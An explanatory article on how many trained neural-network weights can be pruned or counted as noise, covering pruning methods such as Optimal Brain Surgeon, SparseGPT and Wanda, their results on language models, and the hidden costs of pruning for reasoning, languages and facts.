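# How Much of a Trained Neural Network's Weights Is Functionally Irrelevant Noise

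## What it means for a weight to be irrelevant

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly over many steps to improve the network's predictions, so the weights hold what the network has learned. Yet since the late 1980s, engineers have been deleting weights from trained networks, often a large share of them, with little visible harm.

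The size of that dispensable share matters to anyone who wants smaller and cheaper models, and to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's internals what procedure it carries out. Measuring the share requires a definition of "dispensable", and the result depends a good deal on the definition.

### Weights, loss and KL divergence

Most of a neural network's weights are in matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each entry of the new list is a sum of the old entries, each multiplied by its own weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model with 67 million weights. The model represents each position in a text as a list of 768 numbers, and in each of its four layers, one matrix expands that list to 3,072 numbers. Each of these matrices has 768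 × 3,072 weights, or about 2.4 million. At every position, the model gives a probability to each of some 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next.

The loss measures how well those probabilities fit real text. It is the average, over many positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues' model has a loss of 2.71 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen.

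KL divergence compares two sets of predictions with each other and ignores what the text really said. If the original network gives token v the probability p(v), and the altered network gives it q(v), then

KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

summed over all tokens and averaged over positions. It is zero only when the two networks agree exactly. If the original splits its probability 50/50 between two tokens and the altered copy splits it 60/40, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats.

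A change to the weights can leave the average loss the same while increasing the KL divergence from the original network's predictions. This may happen when the change improves predictions at half the positions and worsens them at the other half, because KL divergence counts both shifts. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes the same distinction for compressed language models, between measures of capability, such as accuracy, and measures of distance, such as KL divergence and the number of answers that switch between right and wrong.

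KL divergence, measured in nats, is easier to interpret as the share of positions at which the model's top-ranked token changes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models with their originals. For small alterations, this share is roughly the square root of the KL divergence times a constant between 0.13 and 0.57, depending on the model and the text. A divergence of 0.01 nats thus corresponds to a different top choice at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. The square root arises because a small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, whereas KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed, grows only as ε².

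### Tolerance, inputs and the kind of change

Ablating part of a network means removing it, wholly or partly, and seeing what changes. A weight or group of weights is irrelevant if a given change to it, such as ablation, alters the network's outputs by less than a set tolerance on a specified set of inputs. The share of irrelevant weights is undefined unless the change to the weights, the inputs, the measure of output change and the tolerance are all fixed.

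The share of a model's weights that counts as irrelevant depends on how much added loss is tolerated. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer language model as a much larger table of direct connections between interpretable units, then deleted connections in order of their estimated effect on the output. Deleting 45% of them raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, deleting 70% raised it by about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Among the connections leading from one token that they examined closely, the effects ranged continuously over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap to suggest an obvious cutoff between connections that matter and those that don't.

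It also matters which measure the tolerance applies to. Felicio compared two pruned versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, both with a KL divergence of 0.10 nats from the original on school mathematics problems. One had lost 33.3 points of accuracy on the problems and the other had gained 4.8. A bound on KL divergence limits how far a network's outputs move from the original's, but it doesn't determine how much the accuracy changes.

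Whether a weight is irrelevant depends on the input, because a network does not use all its weights at once. A weight has no effect on a given input if the number it multiplies is zero, or if it feeds a neuron that stays off. Bushnaq and colleagues split the matrices of their model into about 10,000 simple parts that were in use somewhere in the data, and estimated that on average only 205 of them, or 2.1%, were needed at any one position. The parts not needed at one position are needed at others.

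In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed from a 7-billion-parameter model the combinations of weights to which its average loss on a broad sample of text was least sensitive. The model retained its logical reasoning but got worse at reciting memorized passages, doing arithmetic and recalling facts. Someone who tested it only on logic problems would have concluded that those combinations were noise.

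Irrelevance also depends on the kind of change being tested. Setting something to zero is the obvious choice. For the intermediate values that a network computes, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two common alternatives, which are to replace a value with its average over many inputs or with its value on another input. These methods are not interchangeable. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied neurons that carry a true-or-false judgement in four language models, and showed that zeroing and averaging apply different doses of the same disturbance. The dose also varies from prompt to prompt. A weight can be zeroed, shrunk, rounded, or zeroed while other weights are adjusted to compensate. Weights can also be tested singly or in groups, and simple tests of this kind go wrong in two opposite ways.

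### A redundant pair and a cancelling pair

Suppose a network computes

output = min(1, a + b),

where a and b are two paths that both carry the same input x, which is either 0 or 1. The output always equals x. Delete path a, and path b still delivers the right answer. Delete b instead, and a delivers it. A researcher who tests the paths one at a time, restoring each before trying the next, will conclude that 100% of them are removable. But with both gone the output is stuck at 0, so only half can go.

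When two causes are each sufficient for an effect, philosophers of causation call the effect overdetermined. Mueller explains that ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Neither of two sufficient causes passes that test, so an experimenter who removes one part at a time will miss both.

Real networks also contain parts that act as backups for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied circuit in the small language model GPT-2 that completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. Three attention heads (components that move information between positions) contribute most to supplying the right name. Ablating, or disabling, all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads make up for the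 loss. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring one part at a time in the intact network, however carefully, can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless part.

Now consider the reverse case:

output = x + 5x − 5x.

The output is again x. Deleting the second term changes it to −4x, and deleting the third changes it to 6x. Each therefore seems essential, more so than the first term, whose removal shifts the output by only x. But deleting the second and third terms together leaves the output unchanged.

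Testing each term alone misses how the two terms interact. Let the loss be half the squared error, and let x be 1 or −1. Removing both terms then changes the loss by ½·5² + ½·(−5)² + 5·(−5) = 12.5 + 12.5 − 25 = 0. The two squares are the changes from removing each term alone, and the product appears only when both are removed. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) presents a pruning method that accounts for such interactions. The method approximates the increase in loss from removing a set of weights by a sum over all pairs in the set, and searches for sets of weights whose effects offset one another as much as possible.

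Partial cancellation occurs in trained language models. Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues could test downstream of the neurons carrying the true-or-false judgement, 52 oppose those neurons in proportion to the strength of the neurons' signal. This suggests that GPT-2's output may partly recover after the main heads are removed because components that were already opposing those heads now do so less, without any backup switching on. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the team's intervention could reach behave this way. Whichever explanation is right for a given head, ablating the main component alone understates what that component does.

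The two examples give three different tallies, depending on the rule:

| Rule for counting parts as removable | min(1, a + b) | x + 5x − 5x |
|---|---|---|
| Each part, removed alone, leaves the output unchanged | 100% | 0% |
| Largest group that can go all together | 50% | 67% |
| Largest group from which any combination can go, wholly or partly | 50% | 0% |

Bushnaq and colleagues use the bottom row's rule for parameter decomposition, their method of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Under this rule, a cancelling pair counts as important because removing just one member would change the output. The rule is needlessly strict for someone who only wants a smaller network, for whom the middle row's rule is the natural choice.

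### What people mean by noise

Researchers use the word "noise" for at least four things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Some of the randomness in trained weights is left over from initialization, the random values with which training began. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found that the pattern of plus and minus signs in the weight matrices of three trained networks was statistically close to a series of coin flips. In a language model they trained themselves, most weights kept their initial sign. A weight normally changes sign only by passing close to zero, which seldom happens during training. But a random origin does not make a sign irrelevant, because training fitted the sizes of the weights to the signs they already had. Reversing a sign changes that weight's contribution by twice its original size.

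Redundant copies need not be random. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) gives a toy network in which two neurons have identical incoming weights. They always produce the same value h, so if their outgoing weights are a₁ and a₂, together they contribute a₁h + a₂h = (a₁ + a₂)h. Removing one neuron leaves the output unchanged if its outgoing weight is added to the other's. Without that adjustment the output would change, so the definition of irrelevance has to specify what change is made to the weights.

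Networks represent more features than they have dimensions to keep apart, an arrangement called superposition, and the overlap creates connections that serve no purpose. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Its effect on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from the same token, but it always makes the predictions worse, so the connection is slightly harmful rather than strictly irrelevant.

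Finally, the noise may be in the weights' last digits, even if every weight is needed. Felicio found that rounding weights from the usual 16 bits to 4 produced a median KL divergence of 0.108 nats, while rounding to 2 bits changed the top choice at 94% to 100% of positions.

### Fractions of what?

Even when the tolerance, inputs and change are fixed, the "fraction that is irrelevant" can refer to several quantities. One is the fraction of weights, which is the number of removed weights divided by the total number. Another is the fraction of squared size, which is the sum of the squares of the removed weights divided by the sum of the squares of all the weights, so large weights count for more. In x + 5x − 5x, the cancelling pair makes up two thirds of the weights and 50/51, or 98%, of the squared size.

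A percentage of irrelevant directions cannot be converted into a percentage of irrelevant weights. A direction is a particular combination of inputs or of weights. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix whose four entries are all 1 turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into two copies of x₁ + x₂. Zeroing any one weight changes the output, so no weight is removable. But the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, so one of the two independent input directions has no effect. In the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), half the weights are already zero, but the output depends on both directions. Merullo and colleagues removed directions, which can change nearly every weight in a matrix without setting any to zero.

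The fraction of bits that can be removed measures savings in storage. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits a perfect code would need to record the weights of several language models exactly. Weights stored in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 needed only about 11 to 12 bits each. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) attributes the excess to the exponent, the part of the stored number that sets its scale, which takes up 8 bits but carries about 2.6 bits of information. A better code can therefore save about 30% of the bits without changing any weight or output. The fraction of weights, of squared size and of directions removed this way is zero.

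### Why it matters for reading an algorithm

Turner and colleagues describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description of each part that holds in every context. The weights are the natural place to look because they stay the same for every input. However, a reader who assumes that every large connection matters will write down rules the network does not follow, such as completing "IN" with "utions".

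It is just as easy to discard too much. An account of the GPT-2 circuit that listed only the three main heads would describe the intact network fairly well, but it would wrongly imply that ablating those heads destroys the behavior. An engineer who only needs a smaller network with the same outputs can ignore this problem and keep either of two copies of a component. Someone explaining the original network has to describe both copies, because the network contains and runs both.

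Choosing the inputs is also harder for someone trying to understand a network's algorithm than for an engineer. Bushnaq and colleagues want to understand the weights well enough that people could edit a model predictably, or foresee how it will behave on data unlike the data they studied it on. A weight that did nothing on the original data may do something on the new data, and an explanation that left it out as noise would then fail on the data it was needed for.

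## How many weights can be set to zero

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, and the network's sparsity is the share set to zero. There are too many groups of weights to test each one and find the largest that can be removed, since even 100 weights form about 10³⁰ groups. Pruning methods instead give each weight a score and remove the weights with the lowest scores. The share that can be removed depends heavily on how the method scores weights and on whether it can change the weights it keeps.

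### Magnitude and curvature

The simplest score for a weight is its magnitude, or absolute value. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they contribute little to the output, which fails when a small weight multiplies a large input.

In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed scoring a weight by its saliency, meaning how much the training error would rise without it. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have taken too long, so they estimated the rise from the shape of the error around the trained weights. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the error changes by roughly

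g·δ + ½·h·δ²,

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and h is the curvature, or how fast the slope itself changes. Training ends near a minimum, where the slope is zero and the first term vanishes. Deleting a weight w means changing it by δ = −w, so

saliency = ½·h·w².

A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if the error curves steeply in its direction. Take a neuron with the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. Let x₁ be either 8 or −8, let x₂ be either 1 or −1, and let the error be half the squared difference from the original output, averaged over inputs. The curvature for each weight is then the average square of its input, which is 64 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. The saliencies are

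½ · 64 · 0.5² = 8 for w₁, and ½ · 1 · 2² = 2 for w₂.

Magnitude pruning would delete w₁, the smaller weight, and raise the error by 8. Deleting w₂ would raise it by only 2.

The formula treats weights as if they did not interact. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have the same sign 90% of the time. The two saliencies add up to a predicted error increase of 10, but deleting both weights actually raises the error by 16.4, because their contributions usually reinforce each other. Accounting for this requires the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. Le Cun and his colleagues had a network for reading handwritten digits with 2,578 adjustable weights, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. They kept only the diagonal, which holds one curvature per weight.

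Their predictions were accurate until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. Beyond that, the error rose faster than the sum of the saliencies, partly because the sum leaves out interactions between weights. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in training or test error.

### Correcting the weights that stay

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian H. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and at the same time computes the best change to all the others. The saliency of weight q becomes

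w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for that weight. The accompanying change to the whole list of weights is −w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq times column q of H⁻¹.

In the example with inputs that usually share a sign, w₁ now increases from 0.5 to 0.7 when w₂ is deleted. Because x₁ is a fairly good substitute for x₂, the larger w₁ compensates for most of the effect of deleting w₂, and the error rises by 0.72 instead of 2. If the two inputs always had the same sign, raising w₁ to 0.75 would compensate completely.

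The score used to choose which weights to delete can determine whether a pruned network works. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on the XOR problem, where the right output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem without retraining, while the other two could not solve it even after retraining.

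On three small logic benchmarks, their method cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. They also pruned a network that learns to pronounce English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560, retraining it once along the way, and its error on test data fell from 5,259 to 4,701. This improvement suggests that some of the deleted weights had fitted accidents of the training data, which makes them noise in a fairly strict sense. We can't tell from the experiment how many of the 3,986 deleted weights had done so.

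### Pruning language models without retraining

With retraining, image classifiers can lose most of their weights. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) notes that the best methods easily remove 90% of the individual weights of ResNet50, a standard image network. Retraining a language model with many billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so researchers have mostly tried to prune these models in one shot, without retraining. They use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide which weights to remove.

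The usual measure of a language model's performance is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, has a perplexity of 8.35 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Magnitude pruning could remove at most 10% of its weights before performance dropped significantly, and removing 50% raised the perplexity to about 43,000.

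Magnitude pruning easily damages large language models because some of the numbers passing through them are far larger than the rest. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that a few positions in a model's internal lists of numbers hold values about 100 times the typical size. Zeroing those values badly damages the model's predictions. A tiny weight that multiplies one of them can contribute more than a large weight that multiplies an ordinary value, as w₁ does in the example.

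Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's magnitude by the overall size of its input:

score = |w| · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared input values across the calibration text. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output, and leaves the others as they were. If the error is the squared change in one layer's output, the curvature for a weight is its input's squared size, up to a constant. Ranking weights by Wanda's score is then the same as ranking them by ½·h·w². Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron's output at a time, while magnitude pruning assumes that every weight has the same curvature.

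Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity raised the perplexity of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 5.68 to 17.29, while Wanda raised it to 7.26 at the same sparsity. The loss increased by 1.11 and 0.25 nats, respectively.

SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's method, brings back the correction to surviving weights. It treats each weight matrix W as a separate problem. After recording the inputs X that reach the matrix when the model reads the calibration text, it looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ that keeps

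‖WX − ŴX‖²

small, so that the layer's outputs change as little as possible. For this squared error, the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas give the best correction exactly.

Different rows of the matrix lose different weights, so each row would need its own inverse Hessian, and computing them all would be far too slow for a large model. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right, and when it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights further right in the same row. Every row then has the same columns left to adjust, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. This makes the corrections somewhat less effective, but it let Frantar and Alistarh prune OPT-175B in about four hours on a single graphics processor. At 50% sparsity, the model's perplexity was 8.21, slightly better than before pruning. They could remove 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion, with only a small loss.

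### Results for recent models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer models, but they differ in what they remove and which tests they use. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the pruning method Wanda to remove individual weights from the open model Qwen3-32B, without retraining. They measured average accuracy on three multiple-choice exams of general knowledge, medicine and science.

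Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, used structured pruning, which removes whole attention heads and neurons. They report average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and reading. They kept the original weights frozen throughout and did not fine-tune the models (train them further) after pruning, but they used 30 million tokens of text to learn a multiplier for every head and neuron. A multiplier of zero removes a head or neuron. The other multipliers, which cluster around 1 but sometimes exceed it, rescale the heads and neurons that remain. These were therefore adjusted to the removal of the others, though much less freely than in fine-tuning.

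In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed neurons from models specialized in mathematics and programming. They kept the neurons that were more active on the target task than on ordinary questions and conversation, and tested the models before and after fine-tuning. The mathematics scores in the table are the percentage of school word problems answered correctly.

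| Model | Study | Parts removed | Surviving weights | Original score | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Tian and colleagues | single weights | unchanged | 72.46 | 67.34 at 50%; 34.00 at 75%; 24.80 at 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | Huang and colleagues | heads and neurons | rescaled | 72.12 | 71.09 at 20%; 66.48 at 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | Huang and colleagues | heads and neurons | rescaled | 71.61 | 70.67 at 20%; 58.49 at 50% |
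| Qwen3-8B | Huang and colleagues | heads and neurons | rescaled | 68.04 | 65.89 at 20%; 51.82 at 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | Huang and colleagues | heads and neurons | rescaled | 65.38 | 62.99 at 20%; 47.63 at 50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Huang and colleagues | neurons within experts | rescaled | 71.08 | 70.04 at 20%; 63.35 at 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Siam and colleagues | neurons | unchanged | 94.47 | 85.67 at 20%; 57.85 at 35% |
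| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Siam and colleagues | neurons | fine-tuned | 94.47 | 88.25 at 20%; 73.84 at 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Siam and colleagues | neurons | unchanged | 84.0 | 68.92 at 20%; 22.37 at 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Siam and colleagues | neurons | fine-tuned | 84.0 | 74.37 at 20%; 51.25 at 35% |

The percentages in the structured rows are shares of heads and neurons, so they are not exact shares of all the weights. Siam and colleagues, for example, did not prune the attention heads.

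Multiple-choice scores should also be compared with guessing. Each question in Tian and colleagues' exams has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-32B scored about that at 90% sparsity, and at 75% it kept only about a fifth of its original lead over guessing. On Huang and colleagues' nine tests, guessing would average roughly 36%. With half its heads and neurons removed, Qwen3-32B lost about 15% of its lead over guessing, while Qwen3-4B lost about 60%.

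Qwen3-30B-A3B holds up well at 60% for a different reason. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. In such models, Huang and colleagues' method removes more weights from the experts that are seldom used, so much of what it removes is idle on most inputs.

Damage may also not show up in an accuracy score. After Siam and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons from the 7-billion-weight mathematics model, it still answered 68.69% of problems correctly, but in 99.7% of cases it then failed to stop or started repeating itself.

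### Model size and length of training

Larger models in the table degrade less at a given sparsity. Frantar and Alistarh saw the same trend in the OPT family, and they suspect that larger models have more weights than they need. The trend is weaker when measured by loss. At 50% sparsity with Wanda, LLaMA-7B lost almost 6 points of average accuracy and LLaMA-65B lost only 0.3, yet the loss of both models rose by about 0.25 nats. The larger model's predictions got worse, but seldom by enough to change its answer to a multiple-choice question.

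Models trained on more text may have fewer weights that can be set to zero without raising the loss much. Pruning to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT raised the loss of OPT-6.7B by 0.06 nats and that of LLaMA-7B by 0.24. The two models are about the same size, but Meta trained OPT-6.7B on about 180 billion tokens and LLaMA-7B on about a trillion.

A comparison of two later Meta models supports the same conclusion. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from Llama-2-7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Llama-3-8B, trained on about 15 trillion. Removing 12 layers instead of 3 multiplied perplexity by 2.0 to 2.6 for Llama-2-7B and by 3.4 to 16 for Llama-3-8B, depending on the text.

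This is weak evidence at best, because the models in each pair also differ in vocabulary, training data and design. A cleaner test would prune the same model at several points during training.

### Why the removable share is not the share of noise

A result like SparseGPT's does not show that 60% of OPT-175B's weights were noise, for several reasons. Some suggest that the true share is smaller, and others that it is larger.

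Retraining changes the remaining weights, so a pruned network that performs well after retraining may still have lost weights that mattered. Hassibi and Stork describe a case with two weights in which magnitude pruning deletes the wrong one and retraining then makes the other grow to compensate. In LLaMA-7B with half the weights set to zero, fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the original 5.68. The remaining weights could therefore learn to make up for most of the loss. Research on lottery tickets addresses the separate question of whether a pruned network can learn everything again from its early weights.

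The same problem arises without retraining whenever the pruning method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. In the two-weight example, after w₁ is raised, w₂ can be deleted with little effect on the output, even though w₂ contributed to every output of the original neuron. SparseGPT makes adjustments like this throughout the model.

Wanda avoids the problem because it leaves the surviving weights unchanged, and on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity it does about as well as SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the original model already contains a sparse network that works. Adding a step to Wanda that corrects the surviving weights made no difference at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it cut perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65. At high enough sparsity, then, pruning depends on adjusting the surviving weights to compensate for the removed ones. Even at 50%, the sparse network could be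 one of two redundant copies, like the paths a and b in min(1, a + b).

The share of weights that can be removed also depends on the pattern of removal. Tian and colleagues used Wanda to delete half the weights of Qwen3-32B in three ways. The average score was 67.34 when any half of the weights feeding each output could be deleted. It fell to 64.28 when four of every eight neighboring weights had to be deleted, a pattern that suits some hardware better, and to 59.97 when two of every four had to be deleted.

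Removing whole neurons is a stricter test still, because a neuron can be removed only if the network can do without all its weights at once. If half the weights in a matrix were useless but scattered at random, nearly every row and column would contain some useful weights, so almost no entire row or column could be removed. In ResNet50, single-weight pruning can remove 90% of the weights, but Frantar and Alistarh report that removing more than half by whole columns is difficult even with extensive retraining.

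A better score for choosing which weights to remove raises the number that can be removed, even though the network is the same. Magnitude pruning could remove 10% of the weights in OPT-175B, while SparseGPT could remove 60%. The way a method groups weights for comparison also matters. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity by magnitude alone, perplexity was 17.29 if they compared all the weights in a layer with one another and 8.86 if they compared only weights that multiply the same input. Comparing within the same input helps because the size of the input then no longer distorts the ranking.

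The text used to score the weights also affects the result. When Tian and colleagues added examples from the exams' training questions to the calibration data used for scoring, the result for Qwen3-32B with 50% of its weights set to zero rose from 67.34 to 68.36.

No current method is guaranteed to find the best group of weights to delete. Ding and colleagues tested this with layers, which are few enough to try in pairs. Removing layers 27 and 10, the two that did the least harm when removed individually, gave a perplexity of 15.4535. Measuring again after the first deletion led to the same pair. But removing layers 10 and 11 did better, at 15.4279, even though layer 11 ranked third on its own. The difference is small for two layers, but a method that prunes single weights makes billions of such choices.

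A pruning result is therefore a lower bound on how many weights can be removed within a given tolerance, since a better method may remove more. But it can greatly overestimate how many weights had no function in the original network, because it includes weights whose function was taken over by those that remain.

### Super weights

The damage from removing a given share of weights also depends heavily on which ones are removed. Removing the 10% of neurons least specific to mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 94.47 to 92.19. When Siam and colleagues instead removed roughly the 10% most specific to a model's task, performance collapsed completely.

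*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting a single weight can destroy some models' ability to produce sensible text. Setting one such weight in LLaMA-7B to zero raised the model's perplexity more than a hundredfold and reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice tests to about the level of guessing. Deleting about 7,000 other unusually large weights, a few of them larger than that one, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

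The super weight is in an early layer, where it helps produce one extremely large internal value. Later layers carry that value forward and depend on it. Without it, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the". Magnitude alone would not have identified this weight, since larger weights turned out to be dispensable. A count of removable weights would not reveal it either, because it makes up less than a billionth of the weights in LLaMA-7B.

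## What the removed weights were doing

The same deleted weights can look useless when a model is tested in one language and important when it is tested in another. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used the pruning method Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero and compared its answers to questions in nine languages before and after. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili.

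An average score can mislead in the same way, because each kind of input counts only in proportion to its share of the test.

### Why averages miss rarely used weights

Suppose a network needs a certain weight on one input in 100,000, and deleting the weight raises the loss on that input by 2 nats. That is severe damage where it occurs. The probability of the right token falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which would turn 90% into 12%. But the average loss rises by only

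2 × 1/100,000 = 0.00002 nats.

This is too small to exceed any usual tolerance. Removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda raised its loss by about 0.25 nats, more than 10,000 times as much.

Deleting many such weights still raises the average loss only slightly. If 1,000 of them each serve a different kind of input that appears once in 100,000, deleting them all adds 0.02 nats to the average loss. The network then does much worse on 1% of inputs and the same on the rest, so its accuracy on a broad test drops by at most one percentage point.

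Average performance could stay steady after pruning because the removed weights did nothing, or because each did something important but only rarely. To tell which, researchers have to look at particular kinds of input.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that pruning reduces the performance of these models more than that of models on typical language tasks. A pruned reasoning model can even be slower than the original because it writes more, while also giving worse answers.

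Much of the damage from pruning comes from the model failing to finish. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned a 7-billion-weight reasoning model with SparseGPT and tested it on mathematics problems that the original had solved. As sparsity increased from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that ran out of space before giving a final answer rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through.

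Pruning to 60% sparsity does not appear to have deleted the weights responsible for stopping. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving the pruned model the original model's solutions, up to the point where the original had stopped reasoning. The pruned model still gave a probability above 0.92 to the marker that ends the reasoning. When it wrote its own text, however, it often got stuck in loops and never reached a stopping point. In the same test at 70% sparsity, the marker's probability fell to about 0.04.

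Perplexity would not reveal this kind of damage, because it is measured on existing text, where the model never has to continue from its own output. In a long answer the model does, and a slightly stronger tendency to repeat itself can build up over thousands of tokens.

Looping doesn't explain every failure, though. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain layers sharply lowers mathematics and coding scores while leaving the generated text largely free of repetition. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning* (Jing, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruned models added redundant steps on problems they could still solve and left their reasoning incomplete on those they could not.

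### Less common languages

The Swahili result raises the question of whether the deleted weights had stored the answers. Wen and colleagues kept only the questions that the original Qwen3-8B got right both when it answered freely and when it chose from four options. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but could still pick it from the options. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

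The pruned model could still produce many of the right answers. Across all nine languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its most likely next token. But when Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, at least one was right for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. The deleted weights had helped the model rank the right answer above close alternatives, which is a real function even if the answer itself was stored elsewhere.

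The loss seems more severe in some languages than in others. Random sampling recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

The damage also doesn't always depend on how common a language is. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, found that pruning hurts non-English performance disproportionately, but found no consistent extra loss for languages with little training text. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared English with other languages in mixture-of-experts models whose experts had been compressed, using 40 combinations of task and model. Only nine showed a significantly larger loss outside English, and eight of those involved a single task, writing descriptions of web domains.

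### Facts and harder tasks

Weights that store individual facts may be rarely used, since a model needs any one fact only occasionally but uses information from its prompt all the time. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune four models with 13 to 33 billion weights, and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

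| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | memory | 30% |
| Questions about people, places and things (WebQuestions) | memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting text | prompt or memory | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a supporting text | prompt or memory | 60% |
| Questions whose supporting text gives a made-up answer | prompt only | 70% |
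| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | prompt only | 60% |

A trivia test would show that many of the weights deleted at 60% sparsity were needed, even though a test of learning from the prompt would suggest they were dispensable. Merullo and colleagues similarly found that the weight directions with the least effect on average loss matter for recalling facts.

Verbatim memories are even more specific than facts. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that when attention heads that seemed redundant on a chosen benchmark were removed, scores on that benchmark held or improved, but the models reproduced substantially fewer memorized passages. Removing heads at random also reduced memorization, but it severely damaged the models' general ability, with GPT-2-XL's perplexity rising from 10.08 to 146.82.

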